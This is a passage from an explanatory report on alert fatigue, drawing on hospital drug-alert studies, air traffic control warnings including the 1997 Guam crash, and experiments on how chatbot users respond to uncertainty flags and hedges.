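Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial that avoids reverse causation, though in a different setting. Health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a review of many hospital studies that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

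To test for desensitization, the researchers looked at new reminders, which should have been most effective at first if clinicians became desensitized to them. Only six had enough data, covering 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. It probably dropped because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

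This is fairly weak evidence against habituation. The clinicians were already getting thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been used to the format before the new ones arrived. In an earlier study, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. But doctors may have had less reason to keep responding to recruitment requests than to safety warnings.

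### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If a hospital removes alerts that clinicians always override, the override rate will fall even if nobody's behaviour changes. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had accepted 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they had always overridden. They would still accept 70, but out of 500 alerts, so the override rate would be 86%.

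The Johns Hopkins study is more useful because it also measured responses to alerts that the hospital did not change. In January 2014, the hospital stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. The share of medication orders with at least one alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The next table compares the five months before the change with the five months after, for orders that set off a single alert.

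| Alert type | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Other adverse reaction | 23 of 104 (22.1%) | 56 of 208 (26.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, to 3.9%, after the hospital removed intermediate alerts, but clinicians may not have changed how they responded. The hospital couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data. If clinicians were already accepting 3.9% of severe alerts, and there were about as many severe alerts before the change as after, then they had accepted about 1.5% of intermediate alerts (223 of 14,756). In that case, removing the intermediate alerts would alone have raised the average to 3.9%.

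The hospital had hoped that fewer interaction alerts would lead clinicians to pay more attention to the other types. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Acceptance of alerts for other adverse reactions rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. This comparison is also imperfect, because some orders that used to set off several alerts now set off only one and so entered the later counts. But it gives no sign of a general recovery in attention.

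A Japanese hospital removed two types of alert, saving about 13,000 interruptions a month. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed its doctors for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them. One removed alert marked "powerful drugs", and prescriptions for these drugs did not increase afterwards. The other appeared when a prescription had seven or more drugs. The share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point, so that alert may have had a small effect. The researchers did not measure whether doctors responded better to the remaining alerts.

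The strongest evidence for removing alerts comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different times to a system that showed drug interaction alerts only for combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations after the switch. Staff also properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

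The trial measured which drugs patients received, so removing easy-to-ignore alerts could not have improved the result by arithmetic alone. But only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four got them for the first time, which could account for some of the improvement.

Before-and-after studies in this field often have weak designs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 12 of 56 such studies accounted for seasonal influences. Prescribing can change with the time of year, as the flu reminder shows.

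Hospitals may also keep poor alerts for legal reasons. According to PSNet, developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they could be liable if a patient was harmed without a warning.

### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital can make serious alerts look different instead of removing minor ones. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) reviewed 71,350 alerts from one year at two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one of the hospitals displayed alerts differently according to severity.

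| Alerts | Accepted with severity tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The hospital with tiers used "hard stops" that blocked the most dangerous orders, so its 100% acceptance rate for those alerts is not evidence that clinicians paid better attention. Clinicians there also accepted nearly three times as many moderately severe alerts as those at the other hospital, perhaps because the display helped them judge which warnings to take seriously. However, the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and there are no figures from before the tiers were introduced.

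A single alert can also work well when it is specific and recommends a clear action. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes one for bacterial sinusitis. At first, the system recorded when the alert would have appeared without showing it, and 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment. Once doctors could see the alert, 30% did. Doctors typically took seven seconds to acknowledge it. The study compared a pop-up with no visible alert, so it doesn't show whether a message that didn't interrupt doctors would have worked as well.

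### Using records of tolerated drugs

Many allergy alerts concern drugs that the patient has already taken. In 70% of the Alabama alerts, the hospital had given the patient the same drug before, and in 52% it had done so after recording the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts on this basis.

The researchers did not test this in practice. Their estimate assumes that patients tolerated the earlier doses, but they did not check for reactions. They also note that some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who tolerated them before. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype that uses prior tolerance. Its developers reported fewer errors than with ordinary rules, but only on made-up patients.

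The Alabama data also suggest that better filtering would not be enough to restore clinicians' attention. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts about drugs the hospital had a record of giving the patient, and 98.8% of alerts about drugs it had no record of giving them. Suppressing all the alerts about previously given drugs would have cut the year's total from 101,492 to 30,135, of which clinicians would have accepted only 356 if their behaviour had not changed. Some of the patients with no record may have taken the drug at another hospital, but the nearly identical rates make it unlikely that clinicians were deciding mainly by whether the patient was known to tolerate the drug.

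Clinicians might gradually become more attentive after such a large reduction in alerts. Testing this would require turning the filter on and tracking for months how they respond to the remaining alerts, preferably with some departments starting later than others.

### How well the comparison fits AI answers

Most clinical alerts, like most uncertainty flags, don't reveal a mistake, and clinicians have little time to look into each one. PSNet mentions a study in which primary care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. In the chemical plant experiments, when most alarms were false, people ignored many more of them if they had extra work. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured it in patients and visits per year, which is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared.

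Repeated flags could also be a problem for chatbots. If someone asks an AI system to revise a report five times, it may flag the same correct date each time. Once the person has checked the date, the other four flags are useless, like another allergy alert for a drug the patient has already tolerated.

But clinicians can often reject a false alert from what they already know. In Boston, just over half of the recorded reasons for overriding alerts were that the patient had tolerated the drug before. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can't dismiss a false flag as easily. If they override flags as often as clinicians do, they will probably have worse reasons. Or they might respond to more flags, as the nurse practitioners did in New York, though it isn't clear that the nurse practitioners did so because they had less training in pharmacology.

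Accepting a prescribing alert usually means cancelling an order that the clinician has just decided to place. Uncertainty flags may be easier to accept because they cast doubt on a chatbot's answer, which the user may not have acted on yet, rather than on the user's own decision.

Most of these alerts interrupt the clinician, whereas most uncertainty flags would appear beside the answer without interrupting the reader. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest clinical equivalent, a system in a Seoul emergency department that showed each alert as a line of text within the order form. Doctors could carry on without clicking anything. They overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts, a low rate compared with most pop-up systems.

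The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that quiet alerts work better. The system checked each part of an order as the doctor entered it, so some doctors may have been about to change the dose anyway. They would count as having followed the alert even if they never noticed it. Still, the rate varied in a sensible direction, from 57% for the most severely ill patients to 69% for the least ill.

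A hospital has a record of every click on a pop-up. But Yoo and colleagues had to infer overrides from whether the final order addressed the warning, and two clinicians checked a sample against patients' charts. A chatbot company would often have even less evidence. Its log may look the same whether a user ignored a flag or looked up the claim in a book and found it correct.

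## What aviation warnings show

Air traffic controllers also receive many alerts that call for no action, but the main field study of their responses found no sign that false alerts made them slower to act on true ones. One likely reason is that controllers can see the traffic and often act before the alert appears, whereas many chatbot users can't see the evidence behind an answer. Some aviation organizations have dealt with false alarms by switching the warning off.

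### Predicting a hazard from an aircraft's track

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. A minimum safe altitude warning means that an aircraft is getting too low over hills, masts or buildings. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe the basic calculation:

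1. Choose a minimum safe distance and a look-ahead time.
2. Project each aircraft's position from its current track, up to the look-ahead time.
3. Calculate the distance between the two aircraft, or between the aircraft and the obstacle, at each projected position.
4. Show an alert if any of these distances is at or below the minimum.

The look-ahead time has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, choose an instruction and radio it to the pilot, and for the pilot to carry it out. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 20 seconds and probably longer. The radio exchange alone averages about 11 seconds, and an aircraft coming in to land needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing.

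A longer look-ahead gives people more time but produces more false alerts, because aircraft turn. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute. If it turns by 20 degrees, it will be 0.9 miles from its projected path after 20 seconds, 2.7 miles after one minute and 5.5 miles after two. Aircraft at cruising height must typically stay 5 miles apart, so one ordinary turn can remove a conflict predicted two minutes ahead.

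Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft flying towards each other, one of which will turn in 12 seconds. A program that doesn't use flight plans shows an alert, and the conflict then disappears without any action by the controller. Predicting less far ahead might have avoided this false alert, but the warning could then have come too late if the pilot had forgotten to turn. Designers accept many false alerts because a missed collision is much worse.

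Air traffic controllers can often tell whether a conflict alert is true by waiting a few seconds to see whether the aircraft turns. Waiting doesn't help a reader judge a flagged AI answer, so the reader has to look something up.

### How many alerts are unnecessary

Allendoerfer and colleagues compared alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other. They mostly chose the hours and sectors with the most alerts, so their results are not averages for the whole system. "En route" means between airports, and "terminal" means near them.

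| Alert type | Alerts examined | No response | No response, or a response before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Conflict alert, terminal | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warning, terminal | 132 | 61% | 87% |

None of these alerts led to a recorded operational error, such as aircraft coming too close together, so the researchers counted the ones without a response as nuisances. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimate that the same percentages of alerts were unnecessary.

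The 91% comes from only 46 warnings. Most of the aircraft in that group were on special flights, such as military training, that controllers had already arranged. Almost a third of the en route conflict alerts lasted for a single radar update of 12 seconds or less, which is too short for a response to have ended them.

The last column also includes alerts that appeared after the controller had already responded. These may be correct, but they give the controller no new information. *Validation of a new method for designing air traffic control alarms* distinguishes nuisance alarms, which correctly report that a threshold has been crossed but need no response, from false alarms, which report a crossing when there was none. These percentages are therefore more comparable to the hospital figures for irrelevant drug alerts than to a share of false flags.

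In other airspace, nearly all alerts have been false in the strict sense. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), a Cranfield University study, examined all 315 conflict alerts from one West African system over 11 months. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 (99.4%) to be false.

Most of these false alerts came from a fault in plotting aircraft positions, not from the difficulty of prediction. In 229 cases, the system plotted one aircraft twice because its radar position and its broadcast position didn't match, then reported a conflict between the aircraft and its duplicate. Another 29 involved two such duplicates. Fixing this fault would have removed all 258 false alerts without losing a true one, so a higher threshold would have been the wrong remedy for most of the problem. Even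 after the fix, precision would have been only 3.5% (2 of 57).

Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. The system produced less than one alert a day, so volume alone can't explain how the controllers reacted.

### The Guam crash

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 was approaching Guam at night in rain when it hit a hill about three miles from the airport. According to the FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. Guam's radar system had a minimum safe altitude warning, but it covered only a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. That ring is less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and no part of it is near the airport.

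The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, describes the setting as an intentional change to eliminate many nuisance alerts. Staff at Guam prepared the setting in March 1993. The Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to use it until they found a better solution, but there is no record of the agreement.

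The change took effect in February 1995. That July, evaluators noted that the warning was inhibited, but the next software version, in April 1996, kept the same setting. The measure was meant to be temporary, but it had been in place for two and a half years when Flight 801 crashed.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, together with the other two crew members' failure to monitor and cross-check the captain's actions. They listed the captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training as contributing to those failures, and the FAA's inhibition of the altitude warning as contributing to the accident.

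A working system would have given the controller 64 seconds' warning, which the investigators considered long enough to alert the crew. That might not have saved the aircraft, because the controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it to the tower, and the crew had not reacted properly to warnings from the aircraft's own ground proximity system.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce nuisance alarms, but there were still about 18 a day. At that rate, controllers would have received roughly 16,000 nuisance alarms during the two and a half years the warning was off. The alarms were a real problem for controllers, but the FAA could have made the same adjustments before the crash.

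If one controller ignores an alarm, a colleague may still respond, but an organization that turns the alarm off removes the warning for everyone, including later staff who may not know about the change. An AI company could similarly respond to complaints by raising the threshold for uncertainty flags until hardly any answers carry one. Users who had learned to treat unflagged answers as safe might not realise that a missing flag now meant much less.

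Guam was an extreme case, but other facilities have also muted or switched off alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention one where someone had muted the altitude warning's loudspeaker with paper and masking tape. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a working paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic providers to switch off their safety systems completely. One approach control unit turned off its conflict alert because technicians couldn't adjust it to the unit's separation rules. A South American provider used the same telephone ring for every kind of safety alert and silenced it because it would have rung all day, but kept the visual alerts on.

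Designers sometimes suppress warnings deliberately. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots about nearby traffic and, if the threat grows, commands them to climb or descend. To limit nuisance alerts, it gives no commands below 900 feet during a descent. The NTSB's *Airplane Systems Presentation* (2026) explains that the airliner in the January 2025 collision with an Army helicopter in Washington was below this height. As designed, the system gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no command.

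Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest making suppression work more like a snooze button. For example, a controller could silence an alert 75 seconds before a projected loss of separation, and the alert would return if the aircraft got within 45 seconds of one.

### Do false alerts make controllers slower?

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar data from five US facilities. For each of 497 conflict alerts, the researchers determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close together (a loss of separation). They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, and no more losses of separation.

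The journal article *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) reports that 45% of 495 alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true. This pattern is consistent with controllers recognising false alerts and not responding to them. The researchers concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues had urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority.

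A strength of this evidence is that it comes from professionals controlling real aircraft, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even the facility with the most false alerts had a precision of 42%. In the laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when precision was 39% or more, so little fatigue would be expected at any of the five facilities. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, many current confidence signals would have a precision of only 7% to 20% at a useful recall. The closest aviation evidence for such low precision is the West African survey, in which about a quarter of the controllers said they inhibited the alerts.

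Controllers sometimes miss true alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which the NTSB concluded that controllers had not noticed an alert or had not acted on it appropriately. Those cases don't show how often this happens or whether earlier false alerts caused it.

### Seeing the traffic for themselves

Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. In the FAA recordings, controllers also acted before the alert for about two thirds of the aircraft that received a response. When the alert came first, controllers typically took 78 seconds to warn a pilot about traffic and 88 seconds to give an instruction. They seem to have been watching the situation develop and making their own decisions.

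This makes fatigue less harmful. Suppose a controller notices 95% of conflicts unaided, and the alert catches 80% of the rest. Ignoring every alert, rather than responding to each one, would raise the share of conflicts missed from 1% to 5%. For someone who notices only 20% of errors unaided, ignoring equally good alerts would raise the share missed from 16% to 80%.

People who can check the evidence themselves may also avoid alert fatigue, because they can quickly tell true alerts from false ones instead of getting into the habit of ignoring them. In the chemical plant experiments, quick checks nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. The controllers' results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because there was no comparison group without a radar screen.

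When conflicts were harder to visualise from the screen, controllers relied more on the alerting system when it was silent and complied less with its alerts. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will be most likely to trust unflagged answers and disregard flags in subjects where they can't judge the answer themselves.

### Student pilots with another task

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, published by Wickens and Colcombe in 2007, seems to contradict the controller study. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while a small display in the corner of the screen showed nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and they had to click on any that would pass within three miles. They had an imperfect alert to help them. For twelve students, it gave equal numbers of false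 alerts and misses, and for another twelve, it gave more false alerts and fewer misses.

| | Equal errors | More false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Missed conflicts per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| Alerts that were true | 78% | About 70% |
| Students' detection of conflicts (*d*) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Average tracking error | 274 | 245 |

According to the paper's abstract, compliance fell as false alerts increased, but the detailed results are mixed. With more false alerts, responses were about a second slower when the tracking task was easy, and also when the alert had a middle level for uncertain cases, but there was no significant slowdown overall. With the simple on-off alert, response times on true alerts suggested higher compliance in the group with more false alerts.

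That group also did better at both tasks. Its detection score was equivalent to an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for the other group. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain such a large improvement. Responding later may have helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. The two groups also consisted of different people, and each was small.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, and it hardly conflicts with the controller study. Most alerts were true in both groups, and the students could look at the traffic too, although the tracking task left them less time for it. Wickens and Colcombe describe the cry-wolf effects as minor and warn that they could grow if precision fell well below 50%.

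### Which setting a chatbot user resembles

Much like air traffic controllers, some chatbot users can spot problems without relying on warnings. A programmer can run the code, and an accountant can often see that a total is wrong before noticing any flag. These users can dismiss false flags with little effort and will catch some errors that aren't flagged.

Many others ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Unlike a radar screen, which shows where the aircraft are, a chatbot's answer doesn't show whether a date or a dose is right. Someone who can't easily check it is closer to the participants in the first chemical plant experiment, who couldn't check the alarm. Someone who could check but is busy writing a report is more like the student pilots.

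An interface could bring more users closer to the controller's position by showing the relevant source passage beside each flagged claim. If this cut the 2-minute check in the earlier example to 10 seconds, the precision needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from 13% to about 1%. Even flags with only 10% precision would then be well worth checking.

The passage has to settle the question and be independent of the model. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't provide independent evidence, because it may repeat its mistake. For advice, predictions and long chains of reasoning, there may be no short passage that settles the question.

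Controllers also have a professional duty to check alerts, which most chatbot users lack. FAA rules require them to evaluate the reason for a conflict alert "without delay", and investigators may examine their response if something goes wrong. Someone who ignores a flag on a chatbot's answer usually doesn't have to justify that to anyone, so quick access to the evidence might protect them less than it protects controllers.

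## What has been measured in chatbot interfaces

Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured how people react to the first few flags they see. A single flag slightly lowers people's opinion of an answer and makes some of them reject the answer even when it is correct. Few studies, if any, follow chatbot users through weeks of mostly false flags. The closest evidence comes from research on coding agents, in which people were less likely to stop a dangerous command after approving many harmless ones.

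### How much one flag changes people's minds

Warren and colleagues ran the largest experiment on flags for chatbot answers. They showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a correct or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or cautious wording.

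People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers shown with low confidence averaged 3.62, compared with 3.77 for those shown with high confidence, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even the low-confidence average was well above the midpoint of 3.

People were also not very good at spotting errors on their own. They rated correct answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62, a difference about as large as the flag's effect on ratings.

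Warren and colleagues point out that participants didn't have to act on the answer, which may have given them little reason to think about the flag. They also suggest that confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions, but the effect on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics.

### When a flag turns out to be false

After collecting the ratings, the researchers told each person whether the answer was correct, then asked again how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

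Changes in trust differed by only about 0.15 points between high and low confidence. Trust in the chatbot therefore almost certainly rose even among people who had seen one false flag, meaning a low-confidence flag on a correct answer.

Warren and colleagues conclude that it may be better for a chatbot to err towards low confidence, because people punish confident mistakes more harshly. Their interviewees also minded confident mistakes more than false flags. One said a confident mistake would make them "very mad" and probably stop them using AI.

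But the researchers asked about trust in the chatbot's responses, not in its flags. Someone who learns that a flagged answer was right may trust the chatbot more and its next flag less. Both changes would make them less likely to check answers. Measured trust in the chatbot could therefore rise while alert fatigue worsened.

### False flags can make people reject correct answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues measured what people did with flagged answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up directly. Three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but…").

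The table shows how often people's own final answers were correct. Since there were only two options, anyone who rejected a correct answer got the question wrong.

| Copilot's answer | Hedge | Correct without the hedge | Correct with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | First person | 92–93% | 89% |
| Correct | Impersonal | 95% | 83% |
| Wrong | First person | 44% | 52% |
| Wrong | Impersonal | 33% | 48% |

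The hedges helped people reject wrong answers, but they also made some people reject correct ones. The impersonal hedge had a larger effect in both cases. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and have wide margins of error.

Overall, people who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without hedges. The improvement with impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. Neither hedging group did worse on Copilot's correct answers than the group that saw no hedges. People seem to have accepted correct answers without a hedge more readily when other answers had one, which made up for the correct answers they rejected because of a hedge. They seem to have taken a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was correct, although the hedges were random and gave no information about correctness.

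First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On average, they rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". A company may therefore have a commercial reason to show few flags, even if flags would help users find errors.

Villavicencio and colleagues used similar medical questions in an experiment with 192 people. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, in one of four versions: with no uncertainty information, with one score for the whole answer, with a score for each reasoning step, or with doubtful words coloured red.

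| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved people's accuracy. Colouring individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. The single score did worst in the table, but it did not differ significantly from the version without uncertainty information.

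These averages include answers with high and low uncertainty, so they don't isolate the effect of a false flag. The researchers also used the model's own scores without correcting them for overconfidence, to match what current systems might show. Better scores might have helped more, but the questions were so hard that checking did not always help. One participant who reported verifying carefully, and was very confident, got only half of them right.

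### Whether people check flagged answers

A flag can be useful without changing someone's mind if it leads them to check the answer. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people who saw a first-person hedge reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of answers, compared with 23% for answers without a hedge. They did not click on the links in the answer significantly more often. With an impersonal hedge, people spent about 23 seconds longer on the question.

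More detailed uncertainty information can lead people to check answers less often. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web for fewer answers, 25% compared with 34%. The paper reports much lower click rates for the same group elsewhere, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

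The researchers suggest that people used the display as a substitute for checking. It listed the arguments for and against the answer separately and scored each one, so it may have looked as if someone had already checked the answer, although the scores came from the same model that wrote it.

People may check answers more often when it takes only one click. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park put a "View Source" button beside each answer and did not allow other searches. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. Only six people took part, so the percentages could easily be very different in a larger group.

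Self-reports suggest that people check chatbot answers selectively. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified some responses but not all. Only 14 people said they always did. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common methods of checking. One interviewee said they would probably not look at a source if they were in a rush.

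Some designers avoid the problem by not showing doubtful statements. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared several ways of handling doubtful passages with 148 people. One version highlighted the passages in orange, another removed them, and a third made them vaguer, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s", for example. People trusted the AI more when it removed doubtful passages or made them vaguer than when it highlighted them, and they rated the answers about as highly either way.

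Do and Geyer relied on human labels to decide which facts to make vague. An automatic detector would also make many correct facts vague. Readers would no longer see false flags, but they would lose correct details and might not notice. Removing a true passage is also a kind of false alarm, and the reader cannot overrule it.

### Why half of the answers are wrong in these experiments

Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments by Kim, Liao and colleagues, by Villavicencio and colleagues, and by Sohn and colleagues. A high error rate lets researchers use far fewer participants. If only 5% of answers were wrong, about two thirds of participants would see no error in eight questions (0.95⁸ ≈ 66%).

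But such a high error rate also inflates the flags' precision, as in the detector tests on hard questions. Even the random hedges in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues had an average precision of 50%. If only 5% of answers were wrong, random hedges would have an average precision of 5%.

Participants therefore had much less reason to become sceptical of flags. Each person in the hedging groups saw four hedges, and the chance that all four were on correct answers was at most one in 70. With the example detector from earlier (80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate), if 5% of answers were wrong, the first four flags would all be on correct answers for nearly half of users.

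The AI's error rate can reverse a result. In the same experiment, people without AI answers got 74.2% of the questions right, more than any group that saw them, because Copilot was wrong so often. People who saw its answers without hedges were right 88.5% of the time when Copilot was right and 33.0% of the time when it was wrong. On the same questions, people without the AI were right 77.9% and 64.7% of the time. If Copilot had been wrong on only 5% of questions and nothing else had changed, people who saw its answers without hedges would have been right about 86% of the time, and people without the AI about 77%.

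The next table uses the same kind of calculation to estimate the effect the hedges might have at a realistic error rate. It assumes that the example detector chooses which of 1,000 answers to hedge, and that people react as they did in the experiment.

| Answers that are wrong | Hedge | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | First person | 34 | 3–4 |
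| 50% | Impersonal | 61 | 12 |
| 5% | First person | 3 | 6–7 |
| 5% | Impersonal | 6 | 22 |

With the same detector, both hedges make people reject far more wrong answers than correct ones when half of the answers are wrong, but more correct answers than wrong ones when only 5% are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer may do more damage than rejecting a correct one.

The table compares hedged and unhedged answers from the same chatbot. It doesn't show that people would be better off with a chatbot that never hedged, because hedging some answers may make people more willing to accept the others. If the chatbot were usually right, people might also pay less attention to its hedges, or look the answer up instead of choosing the opposite one.

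The short sessions are also a limitation, because participants had little time to get used to the flags. They typically finished in about 20 minutes in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, and in about 24 in the one by Villavicencio and colleagues. Many knew that the researchers were interested in how they used AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the prominent links and search box also encouraged people to check.

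Even so, a few of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants said the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers", which made them less willing to rely on it. They may have been starting to learn to discount the signals, but eight questions are too few to tell.

### What happens over a longer series of answers

To detect fatigue, a study has to measure people's responses at least twice. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) comes closer to this than the medical experiments. People saw a long series of AI answers with confidence scores and placed bets that showed how much they trusted the AI. The researchers included up to nine wrong answers with high confidence scores early in the series.

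The mistakes had a lasting effect. People who saw five mistakes, all before the 19th answer, bet 5.3 on average after the 40th answer, compared with 6.8 for people who saw none. More mistakes did not always lower bets further, since people who saw nine bet 5.8.

The researchers also tested correct answers shown with low confidence, the equivalent of false flags, and found that these reduced trust less than confident mistakes did. This agrees with Warren and colleagues' interviews, but again concerns trust in the AI as a whole. To detect learned discounting, researchers would need to test whether people started betting more on low-confidence answers after many had turned out to be correct.

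Elangovan and colleagues tested their browser extension for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users, who saw its chips and highlights in their own conversations. Nearly all of them said they had become more aware of possible harms from AI. One wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But greater awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behavior.

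This isn't evidence of fatigue, because if people didn't change their behaviour when the flags were new, there was no response to wear off. Most of the 14 kinds of problem that the extension checked for were also unrelated to uncertainty, and people may have reacted differently to a warning about an invented citation than to one about flattery.

The study shows that researchers can test flags in people's own conversations. The extension let users lower its sensitivity or pause it. In a study lasting several months, researchers could count how many people did either after a run of false flags, which would be a clearer sign of fatigue than a questionnaire.

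### A disclaimer on every answer

Disclaimers that appear on every answer can't teach people to discount them the way false flags do, but people may stop noticing them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a disclaimer can work when people are paying attention. They asked 419 people to rate 18 chatbot answers, of which six were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half of the people saw a warning under every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

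| Answer | Average rating without disclaimer | Average rating with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly wrong | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously wrong | 2.56 | 2.30 |

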